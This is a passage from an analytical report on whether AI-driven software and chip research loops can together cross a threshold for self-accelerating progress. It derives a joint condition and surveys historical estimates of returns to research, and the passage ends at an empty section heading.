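# Whether the software and hardware feedback loops in AI research can together cross the threshold for self-accelerating progress

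## The software loop, the hardware loop and the threshold

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can speed up research on AI software (the algorithms, data and training methods behind a model) and hardware (the chips that train and run it). Each line of research forms a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research yields better AI. Such a loop does not necessarily make progress accelerate, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If ideas become scarce quickly enough, progress slows no matter how many AI researchers join in. The question is whether the two loops together can sustain accelerating progress when neither can alone, and whether published estimates of their strength suggest that they will.

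Suppose that AI systems do all the research on software and chips, and that doubling the total research ever done on either one makes it 1.5 times as good. With the software loop alone, a doubling of research makes the AI workforce only 1.5 times as large, so the next doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows. The hardware loop alone slows in the same way. With both loops running, the gains multiply. Software that is 1.5 times as good does 2.25 times as much work on chips that are also 1.5 times as good, so each doubling of research in both fields more than doubles the workforce, and progress speeds up.

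### What the two loops improve

Software quality (S) is how much useful AI work a given amount of computing yields. It depends on the model's design and training, and on the prompts and auxiliary programs used with it. Some improvements reduce the computing needed for an existing ability and others create a new ability, so they are hard to measure on one scale. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, puts both in the same unit by counting a new ability as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's intellectual output as much as a doubling of efficiency would.

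Hardware quality (H) is how much computing a dollar of chips buys. If AI companies spend a constant amount on chips, doubling H eventually doubles their physical computing. Effective compute is physical computing multiplied by software quality (S), so a gain in S or H raises it in proportion. AI labour, the research or other work that AI systems do, is assumed to be proportional to effective compute, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers that can run.

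That last step is a simplification. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that a model built this way describes an explosion of efficiency or labour but leaves out intelligence, because adding copies of a researcher doesn't make the researcher cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into raising intelligence, and presumably would if that were more productive.

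Because people still do some of the research, the analysis also needs the automated share (f). For a given kind of research, this is the percentage by which effective research input rises when AI labour rises by 1%, and it ranges from 0 to 1. At f = 0.3, doubling AI labour raises research input by only 23%, while at f = 1 it doubles research input. The automated share explains why feedback loops are common in technology but explosions are not. Better chips have long powered better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, but people did most of the work of designing the next chip. AI research may differ because AI systems could take over a growing part of the process, so that each software advance speeds up more of it than the one before.

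### When one loop accelerates by itself

The usual model of a single loop comes from the economics of growth. Ord traces it to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Applied to software, it reads:

dS/dt = δ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which software quality improves. R is research input, and δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects the efficiency lost when people work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers help only as far as the work divides into separate useful tasks whose results can be combined. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. The larger β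 is, the more research it takes to improve an already good technology by another 1%.

With a constant number of researchers and a positive β, the growth rate in this equation falls towards zero. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the steady growth of the population that supplies researchers. Full automation changes the equation because software quality now determines the size of the research workforce. With physical computing fixed at C, research input R equals C × S. Putting that into the equation and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

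growth rate of S = δ × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves and each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for acceleration is therefore r = λ/β > 1.

The ratio r is also the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles, known as the returns to research. This means it can be estimated from historical data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, stress that the input is cumulative. Doubling the staff does not immediately double the technology, because its current level depends on all the research done so far. By their definition, 200 people working for a year supply twice the input of 100 people working for a year. Ord uses r for a different expression, 1 + λ − β. Both versions exceed 1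 when λ is larger than β, but their values differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio used here is 2 and Ord's r is 1.5.

Three runs of the model show the effect of the threshold. All assume full automation, fixed physical computing, no loss from parallel work (λ = 1) and a first doubling of software quality in one month. The run at r = 0.7 is Forethought's, and the other two use the same arithmetic.

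| Returns to research (r) | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 times | 30, 26, 22, 19, 16 |

In every run, the AI workforce doubles each time software quality doubles. At r = 0.7, the work needed for the next doubling grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At r = 1, the two grow at the same rate and software improves exponentially. At r = 1.3, the work needed still increases, but the workforce grows faster, so each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last. A smaller λ makes these changes smaller but doesn't reverse them. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last instead of 35%.

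If the run at r = 1.3 continued indefinitely, it would complete infinitely many doublings in a little under seven months. This is explosive growth in the technical sense, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and the model reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. The usual claim is that the accelerating curve may fit well over some large range of capabilities, until growth meets a limit that the equation omits. Davidson and colleagues include the limit through r, which they say must eventually drop below 1 as a technology approaches what physics allows. Their historical example is the human population, which took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings. They treat this acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve.

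The single-loop model also leaves out bottlenecks, which are inputs that AI labour cannot replace well and whose slow growth holds back overall progress. In software research, the most obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Time lags, such as the months it takes to train a new model, are a related problem.

### Acceleration and starting speed

The threshold determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of growth when automation arrives depends mainly on the size of the AI workforce at that time. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to roughly one or two, even if growth did not accelerate after that.

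The early speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether a loop is above the threshold. In Forethought's run at r = 0.7, which is below the threshold, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compared this with the yearly improvement of leading systems in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. Progress then slows, and the second year brings only about a fourfold gain. A loop with r = 1.3 is above the threshold, but if its first doubling takes two years, software stays behind the r = 0.7 run for almost twelve years and then runs away within the next two.

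A loop below the threshold doesn't have to die out if something outside it keeps growing. If physical computing grows at a steady rate because companies keep buying chips, software quality in the model settles into balanced growth, at a constant rate equal to r/(1−r) times the growth rate of computing. At r = 0.7, computing that grows 10% a year gives software that improves about 23% a year and AI labour that grows about 33%. At r = 0.9, the same growth in computing gives software that improves 90% a year. A software loop just below the threshold therefore greatly amplifies growth in computing, so it matters a lot whether AI labour can also speed up the improvement of chips.

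### Good's argument and what it left out

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the model. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

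Good's argument shows that a feedback loop exists, but he gave no reason to think that each turn of the loop will be as large or as quick as the one before. His conclusion does not follow without that premise. In the terms of the model, his argument includes λ but omits β. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise explicitly as a "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the premise into a quantitative question about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment.

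Yudkowsky also considered what a sceptic might assume instead of this premise. In many computing problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that put a million units of work into improving itself would gain about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 would add almost nothing. The loop's r would be close to zero, and if AI research resembled those problems, no plausible degree of automation would make progress explode. Yudkowsky leaned the other way, arguing that evolution had not needed exponentially more effort to turn earlier hominids into modern humans. Neither argument rests on direct measurements of AI research, and later work has mostly used data on how much software and chips have improved per unit of research.

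An early argument about chips had the same gap. Ord recounts a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI takes over the work of doubling computing speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and need one year for the second, half a year for the third, and so on, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Ord notes that improving chips has in fact required more and more labour and capital.

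### Chip technology, chip production and three kinds of explosion

Solomonoff's loop concerned better chips, but AI could also increase computing power by making more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes chip technology from chip production. Chip technology is the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. It yields better chips from the same number of factories. Chip production is the physical work of mining the materials and building and running the factories, and automating it would take advanced robots.

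Adding the software loop to these gives the three kinds of explosion in the title:

- In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven gains in software suffice for accelerating progress.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs AI-driven gains in both software and chip technology, while physical labour can remain in human hands.
- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs the automation of chip production too.

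Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in that order. Software research happens on computers inside the AI companies, which can collect training data from it. Chip research is also largely intellectual work, but its tasks are more varied, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and it requires physical experiments. The earlier loops would keep running after the later ones start, so a software loop that does not cause an explosion on its own may still contribute to one later.

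The loops also differ in how much room they have for improvement. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, chip technology by about 6 more, and chip production by about 5 more using energy captured on Earth. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the limits are far enough away for the threshold to matter, because a loop only one or two doublings from its limit would have no time to accelerate, whatever its initial r.

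Here, "hardware loop" means the chip-technology loop, and chip production is covered only where a model or forecast includes it. An AI-technology explosion is therefore the case in which the software and hardware loops each fall short of the threshold alone but cross it together. With partial automation, this requires f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1, where S stands for software and H for hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint condition of this kind for networks of research sectors.

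## Theory: why two weak loops can be strong enough together

In the joint condition, f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1, the strengths of the two loops add up because better software and better chips both increase AI labour, and the larger workforce then does research on both. The condition follows from the growth equation for a single loop and a few lines of algebra. The values of r in the worked examples are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates.

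### Why the strengths add

Suppose first that AI systems do all the research on software and chips, and that AI companies spend a constant amount on chips each year. In the long run, physical computing is then proportional to H, and AI labour is proportional to S × H. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

g_A = g_S + g_H

Here g_A, g_S and g_H are the yearly growth rates of AI labour, software quality and hardware quality. These rates compound continuously, so 100% a year means growth by a factor of about 2.7.

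The equation for one loop gives the growth rate of software as δ × R^λ × S^(−β), where R is research input. This rate stays constant only if research input grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas, which means that λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. On a steady path, software therefore grows at λ/β, or r_S, times the growth rate of its research input. The same reasoning gives r_H for chips. If each field always receives the same fraction of AI labour, research input in both fields grows at the rate g_A, and a steady path has to satisfy two equations:

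g_S = r_S × (g_S + g_H)

g_H = r_H × (g_S + g_H)

Adding them gives:

g_S + g_H = (r_S + r_H) × (g_S + g_H)

The two technologies can keep growing at constant rates by themselves only when r_S + r_H is exactly 1.

For example, suppose r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, which sum to 1.2, and software is improving 7% a year and chips 5%, so AI labour grows 12% a year. Research input growing at 12% can sustain software growth of 0.7 × 12 = 8.4% and chip growth of 0.5 × 12 = 6%. Both rates are higher than the current ones, so both technologies improve faster. AI labour then grows faster too, which keeps the sustainable rates above the actual ones, so growth continues to speed up.

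If r_S = 0.6 and r_H = 0.3, they sum to 0.9. When software improves 6% a year and chips 3%, AI labour grows 9%, which can sustain only 5.4% growth for software and 2.7% for chips. Growth in both technologies slows and, without outside help, fades towards zero. All four values of r in these examples are below 1, so none of the loops would accelerate alone. In the example that opened the report, each doubling of research made a technology 1.5 times as good. That corresponds to an r of about 0.58, so the r values of two such loops sum to about 1.17.

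Dividing the AI workforce between two fields slows each field at the start, but it need not weaken either loop, because the threshold depends on how fast research input grows, not on how large it is. A field that receives a tenth of the workforce still gets twice as many researchers when the workforce doubles.

A system above the joint threshold may still slow down at first. Suppose that r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, as before, but that software starts out improving 100% a year and chips only 10%, perhaps because AI systems took over software research when its workforce was already huge. AI labour then grows 110% a year, which can sustain growth of only 77% in software but 55% in chips, so software progress slows and chip progress speeds up. With no loss from parallel work (λ = 1), the growth of AI labour falls from 110% to about 100% over the first year, then recovers and passes its starting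 rate after roughly two years. An observer with data from only the first year could mistake this for a software loop that will keep slowing.

### Partial automation

People will still do some of the research when the loops begin to matter. The standard way to include them is to write research input as a product of human labour and AI labour, in which AI labour has the exponent f and human labour has the exponent 1 − f. If the number of human researchers is constant, 1% more AI labour then raises research input by f%, which is how the automated share was defined. Research input in software grows at f_S × g_A instead of g_A, and the steady-path equations become:

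g_S = f_S r_S × (g_S + g_H)

g_H = f_H r_H × (g_S + g_H)

Adding the two loops' contributions as before puts the threshold at f_S r_S + f_H r_H = 1. The left side is the joint sum, J.

More automation in one field can make up for less in the other. With r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, fully automated software research contributes 0.7, so the system crosses the threshold once the automated share of chip research passes 0.6. If only 0.8 of software research is automated, it contributes 0.56, and the automated share of chip research must pass 0.88. If the two shares stay equal as they rise, the system crosses the threshold at about 0.83.

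How much a given automated share contributes depends on the returns to research. If r_H were 3, an automated share of 0.1 in chip research would contribute 0.3, just enough to bring a fully automated software loop with r_S = 0.7 to the threshold. A field with high returns can therefore matter a lot while people still do most of its work, so a forecast of when AI will fully automate chip research isn't enough to determine when the hardware loop will start to matter.

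Growth in the number of human researchers affects the speed of progress but not the threshold. Like growth in spending on chips, it enters the equations as an external input and does not change J. The automated shares do change J, and they are likely to rise as AI improves. A system can therefore start below the threshold and cross it later, even if r_S and r_H stay the same.

### How each loop feeds the other

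We can also derive this condition by following one improvement around both loops. In the single-loop model, a software loop below its own threshold multiplies growth in physical computing by r_S/(1−r_S). Likewise, a hardware loop below its own threshold multiplies growth in software by r_H/(1−r_H).

With r_S = 0.7, the software factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If chips improve 1% a year, software ends up improving about 2.33% a year. With r_H = 0.5, the hardware factor is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so software growth of 2.33% sustains chip growth of 2.33%. One trip around the two loops has raised chip growth from 1% to 2.33%, and each further trip raises it again. With r_S = 0.6 and r_H = 0.3, the factors are 1.5 and about 0.43, so one trip lowers chip growth from 1% to about 0.64%, and each further trip lowers it again.

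The system accelerates when the product of the two factors is greater than 1:

r_S/(1−r_S) × r_H/(1−r_H) > 1

Since both values of r are below 1, multiplying out the denominators keeps the direction of the inequality:

r_S r_H > (1−r_S)(1−r_H) = 1 − r_S − r_H + r_S r_H

The term r_S r_H cancels, leaving r_S + r_H > 1. With partial automation, f_S r_S and f_H r_H replace r_S and r_H throughout.

This version shows why a loop that falls just short alone needs little help. At r_S = 0.9, the software factor is 9, so any hardware loop with r_H above 0.1 is enough for an explosion. At r_S = 0.5, the software factor is only 1, and r_H has to be above 0.5. Whether r_S is 0.9 or 1.1 determines whether software can explode alone, but even a weak hardware loop would make that distinction much less important in the long run.

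### Fast growth below the threshold

Falling short of the threshold doesn't make the connection between the loops unimportant. Suppose that spending on chips, which was constant so far, grows 10% a year. This adds an outside source to the growth of AI labour:

g_A = 10% + g_S + g_H

Replacing g_S + g_H with J × g_A gives g_A = 10%/(1−J). With r_S = 0.6 and r_H = 0.3 under full automation, J is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so AI labour grows 100% a year. Software contributes 60 percentage points of that growth, chips 30 and spending 10.

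If the loops ran separately, AI that improved only software would raise software quality by 15% a year, and AI that improved only chips would raise chip quality by about 4%, which adds up to about 19%. When the loops are connected, S × H grows by 90% a year, compounded continuously, or a factor of almost 2.5. Most of this growth comes from the connection, which neither single-loop calculation includes.

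The formula is very sensitive near the threshold. With the same spending growth, S × H improves by 40% a year at J = 0.8, 90% at J = 0.9, and 190% at J = 0.95. Returns to research are so hard to measure that an error of 0.05 in J would be small, but raising J from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the long-run growth rate.

Growth takes time to settle at these long-run rates, so they are a poor guide to the first few years. With λ = 1 in both fields and spending that grows 10% a year, the gap between actual and long-run growth halves about every seven years once the system is near its steady path. Growth may take decades to climb to 90% if AI labour is scarce when automation begins, or it may start well above 90% and decline towards it if the AI workforce is already enormous.

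### How quickly progress accelerates above the threshold

When the joint sum J is above 1, its size also determines how sharply progress accelerates. Assume again that AI does all the research, that spending on chips is constant, that λ = 1 and that the two technologies have settled into a stable mix. If cumulative research in both fields doubles, software doubles r_S times and hardware doubles r_H times, so effective compute doubles J times. Each doubling of effective compute therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/J).

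The work needed for each doubling rises by the same factor from one doubling to the next. Meanwhile, the AI workforce doubles. The time needed is the work divided by the workforce, so each doubling takes

2^(1/J) / 2 = 2^(−(J−1)/J)

times as long as the last. At J = 1.2 the ratio is 0.89, and at J = 6 it is 0.56. The table applies the formula to a system whose first doubling takes one year. The formula and the table are simple arithmetic on the model, not published results.

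| Joint sum (J) | Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Years for the first ten doublings | Years until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.16 times | 1.08 times | 14.5 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1.12 times | 0.56 times | 2.3 | 2.3 |

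Crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean a sudden explosion. Ten doublings of effective compute, roughly a thousandfold increase, take only modestly longer just below the threshold than just above it: about 11.8 years at J = 0.95 and 8.7 years at J = 1.05. Davidson, Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their growth model, that output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback is only just strong enough.

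A larger J also brings diminishing benefits. The ratio in this model can't fall below one half, however large J is, because the workforce only doubles with each doubling of effective compute and the work needed for each doubling never shrinks. Losses from parallel work weaken the acceleration further. If λ is 0.5 in both fields, the ratio rises from 0.89 to 0.94 at J = 1.2 and from 0.56 to 0.75 at J = 6.

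At J = 6, the tenth doubling in the table would last about two days. AI companies would have to train new models, or design, manufacture and install new chips, within that time. The equations allow this because they include no delays. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time needed to go around the loop quickly approaches zero, so the last column of the table describes an idealised model and is not a forecast.

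### The general result for networks of sectors

Davidson and colleagues built a general model of an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. It is a semi-endogenous growth model, meaning that research drives technology but steady progress needs ever more research input. Two technologies that both multiply the same workforce are a special case of this model.

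Their condition for explosive growth uses a table of numbers called a feedback matrix, which records how strongly each technology drives the growth of every other. For the two loops, it can be written like this:

| | Effect of 1% faster growth in software | Effect of 1% faster growth in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| On sustainable software growth | f_S r_S | f_S r_S |
| On sustainable hardware growth | f_H r_H | f_H r_H |

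The matrix converts any growth rates for the two technologies into the rates that they can sustain, which can then be put back in for another round. With r_S = 0.7, r_H = 0.5 and full automation, growth of 1% in each gives 1.4% for software and 1% for chips. The next round gives 1.68% and 1.2%. After the first round, both rates rise by a factor of 1.2 each time. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, which measures how much the whole network amplifies growth each round. Here it equals f_S r_S + f_H r_H, because the entries within each row are the same.

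*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general result to AI progress. Each entry in its matrix is the percentage by which one input's rate of increase rises when another input is 1% larger. Growth accelerates by itself when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. The entries also account for progress getting harder as a technology advances, so the eigenvalue differs from J, but it crosses 1 at the same point. The paper builds on the innovation-network model and shares an author with that paper, Basil Halperin, so it restates the result rather than confirming it independently. Burtsev (2026) reached a similar threshold through the mathematics of systems with delays, and found in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a network of laboratories that share their improvements can amplify itself even when no single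 laboratory can.

For a system with one technology, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links along each feedback loop, then add the results for all the loops. Because the strengths are multiplied, one very weak link can disable a loop. When several technologies accumulate separately, this sum is generally not enough, and the eigenvalue takes its place.

The matrix is useful when the links have different strengths. Suppose AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms but less good at designing chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this kind of gap, distinguishing narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that matter for the wider economy. If only part of each software gain carries over to chip research, the matrix entry for software's effect on hardware shrinks. With r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, the system stays above the threshold only if at least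 43% of each gain (measured as a percentage rise in AI labour) carries over. Below that, software progress is too narrow to start the joint explosion, even though r_S + r_H is still 1.2.

### The economic loop through output

So far, we have assumed that spending on chips is constant or grows at a rate set outside the model. If AI also does useful work in the rest of the economy, it raises output, and higher output pays for more computing. This economic feedback loop adds to the software and hardware loops in research.

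In their column, Davidson and colleagues compare economies with and without AI workers. Without AI workers, people save part of their output and turn it into machines, which produce more output. This feedback loop can't produce explosive growth, because each additional machine adds less than the one before when the number of workers is fixed. When AI does some of the work, extra computing also supplies extra workers. Growth then becomes explosive if there are increasing returns, which in their account means that each dollar spent on running AI models eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

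A simplified calculation shows how this loop enters the sum. Let f_Y be the automated share of the work that produces goods and services. Assume that AI companies always spend the same fraction of the economy's output on chips, that wages make up 60% of the cost of production, and that f_Y is 0.1. If AI labour rises 1%, output at first rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06%. People invest part of the extra output in ordinary machines and buildings, which raise output further. When these have grown in proportion, output is up by 0.1%, the same as f_Y. Spending on chips rises in step, so it grows at f_Y × g_A, and the growth of AI labour becomes:

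g_A = f_S r_S × g_A + f_H r_H × g_A + f_Y × g_A

The threshold is therefore f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_Y = 1. If the two research terms sum to 0.9, the total exceeds 1 once AI does more than a tenth of the work in the wider economy. If AI did all of that work, f_Y would be 1, and the economic loop would reach the threshold on its own.

Research outside software and chips, such as on medicines or manufacturing, also contributes because it raises output. In the same calculation, its contribution is the automated share of this research times its returns, divided by the share of wages in production costs. Dividing by the wage share accounts for the extra investment in machines and buildings that higher productivity makes possible. This general research is one reason the condition includes the wage share. The column lists the wage share as one of three things that determine whether growth is explosive,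 along with the degree of diminishing returns in the technology sectors and the automated share in each sector.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar three-part sum for a system in which the only research is on algorithms. The first part is the software loop, equivalent to f_S r_S. The second runs from economic output to more training computing and data, which make AI more capable directly. The third runs from output to more computing for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up research on algorithms. If AI had no effect on output, the second and third parts would be zero. Their model has no separate chip research, and they leave the extension to several research sectors for future work.

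The second part of their sum is a loop that runs through the economy. More capable AI increases economic output, the added output pays for more training compute, and the added compute makes AI more capable again. If this loop were strong enough, AI progress would accelerate through economic growth alone, without better algorithms. Estimating all three parts of the sum requires five more quantities than estimating the software loop alone, including the effect of AI capability on economic output. Cunningham and colleagues focus their calibration on the software loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

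The economic loop can also run through a single company. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already and could accelerate AI capabilities even without a large effect on the wider economy. They add that outside investment, not revenue, pays for much of what AI companies spend. Investors can therefore start the loop before AI has earned the money, and they can also stop it by withdrawing funding.

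One company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry may not be able to. If prices rise because factories can't keep up, computing power grows more slowly than spending, and f_Y overstates the strength of the loop. Expanding chip production for the whole industry requires new factories and power plants, so the economic loop overlaps with the chip-production loop.

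Proving that growth reaches infinity in finite time takes more than showing that steady growth is impossible. For two research loops in a stable mix, it is enough that the doubling times shrink and add up to a finite total. The proof is harder when machines and computing are built up from output. Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation describes a single loop, reported that Philip Trammell had found an error in the proof of one such result in a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and himself. Trammell supplied a correct proof, so the result still holds. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026), a note written with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, later gave a shorter proof that the AI system had produced.

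### What the simple sum assumes

The sum f_S r_S + f_H r_H depends on three main assumptions: software and hardware both multiply the same AI labour, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is one, and each field receives a constant share of research resources.

The first assumption means that a 1% gain in either technology always raises AI labour by 1% in both fields. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence against this from Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who report that progress in algorithms has mostly helped models trained with very large amounts of computing. An algorithm that helps only at large scale is of little use if computing stops growing. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computing to exploit them. Beyond that point, capability depends on computing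 alone and rises with its square.

If this extreme case holds for AI labour and chip quality, software research no longer contributes to the joint threshold and the contribution of hardware doubles. With full automation, r_S = 0.7 and r_H = 0.5, the sum falls from 1.2 to 1, exactly at the threshold. With r_S = 0.6 and r_H = 0.3, it falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A software loop would then stall on a fixed stock of chips, however high its returns had been, and would need better chips to restart. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected computing to keep growing, in which case they could look for different algorithms if that growth stopped.

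The elasticity of substitution measures how easily AI labour can take the place of human labour. If it equals one, 1% more AI labour raises research input by f%, whether AI labour is scarce or abundant. Davidson and colleagues assume a value of one, following the economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, and acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks. If people must still do some tasks because AI can't easily replace them, f falls as AI labour grows. A system could then begin above the threshold and drop below it, unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to push f back up.

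Constant shares matter because the derivation treats growth in AI labour as growth in research input. If AI labour grows 12% a year but the fraction assigned to chip research falls 2% a year, input to chip research grows only 10%. If the fraction rises instead, input grows faster than AI labour for as long as the rise lasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Such growth can speed up progress sharply, but it has to end as the share approaches 100%. Until then, an observed acceleration might come from moving computing into AI research, even if J were below 1.

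## Historical data: estimated returns to software and chip research

Whether J exceeds 1 depends on r_S and r_H, and both are estimated from past research. The basic method is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research that went into it, because a technology on a steady path grows r times as fast as its research input. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 92% a year. The number of people publishing on the subject grew by about 64% a year. The ratio gives an r of about 1.45, so each doubling of research brought roughly one and a half doublings of efficiency.

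Nearly all the software estimates draw on the same few data series. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns for five kinds of software, and growth models from 2026 still use its values. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion combines these estimates with other evidence. Davidson and Houlden built on that report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and chose a central value for a simulation. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. For chips, the standard source is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). Davidson also estimated the returns for chips in an earlier report.

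| Technology | Period | Research input | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: chess engine | 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.83 | 0.68–0.98 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Software: linear programming | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Software: training for image recognition | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
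| Software: data needed for reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Software: solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Software: algorithms in general | Several decades | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | about 4 | – | Forethought |
| Software: AI, computing grows | Judgement | Several measures | – | 1–4 | Forethought |
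| Software: AI, computing fixed | Judgement | Several measures | – | 0.5–2 | Forethought |
| Software: AI, computing fixed | Judgement | Several measures | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Software: frontier laboratories | – | – | – | 1.2–1.8 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Chips: transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Research spending divided by wages | about 5 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Chips: computing per dollar | Long run | Cumulative research spending | about 7 | – | Davidson |
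| Chips: computing per dollar, graphics chips | 2006–2022 | Cumulative research spending | about 5 | – | Davidson |

The ranges mean different things. The chess range is one standard error on either side of the estimate. The other ranges from the survey are 90% intervals that hold only if the model behind them is right. The rest are judgements or spreads across several estimates.

### When the simple division misleads

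The simple division can be far off, as it is for chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the two gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements and got 0.825, about a third as much.

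The two answers differ because chess software was not on a steady path. With the fitted values, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain software growth of only about 19%. Observed growth was 55%, and much of it came from gains that, under the equation, should fade. One was a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted estimate is the best-supported number in the survey, but its standard error is too large to rule out an r of 1 or more.

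For the other four kinds of software, the survey had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. It started from a very wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5, and used that average to narrow the range. For image recognition, the result is almost the same as simple division gives. For linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, simple division gives 1.51 and the survey estimates 1.08. Part of that gap comes from the starting assumptions, under which slow progress tends to imply low returns, so the 1.08 is not good evidence that linear programming is near the threshold.

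Even a long data series may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. When research and technology both grow at steady rates, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio r. In the figures that Bloom and colleagues used for productivity in the whole US economy, research and technology are so closely correlated that 67 yearly observations give about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. This uncertainty does not affect whether the threshold is crossed, since λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 both give r = 5. It does affect estimates of how sharply progress speeds up beyond the threshold, which also depends on λ.

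All of these methods also assume that r stays the same as a technology improves. Forethought defends this assumption by arguing that if a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several factors of ten, each doubling of total effort should bring roughly the same proportional gain. The costs of many manufactured goods follow a similar pattern as cumulative production doubles. Forethought calls this evidence mostly speculative or indirect, and says that an error in the assumption could overturn its analysis.

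### What the software figures measure

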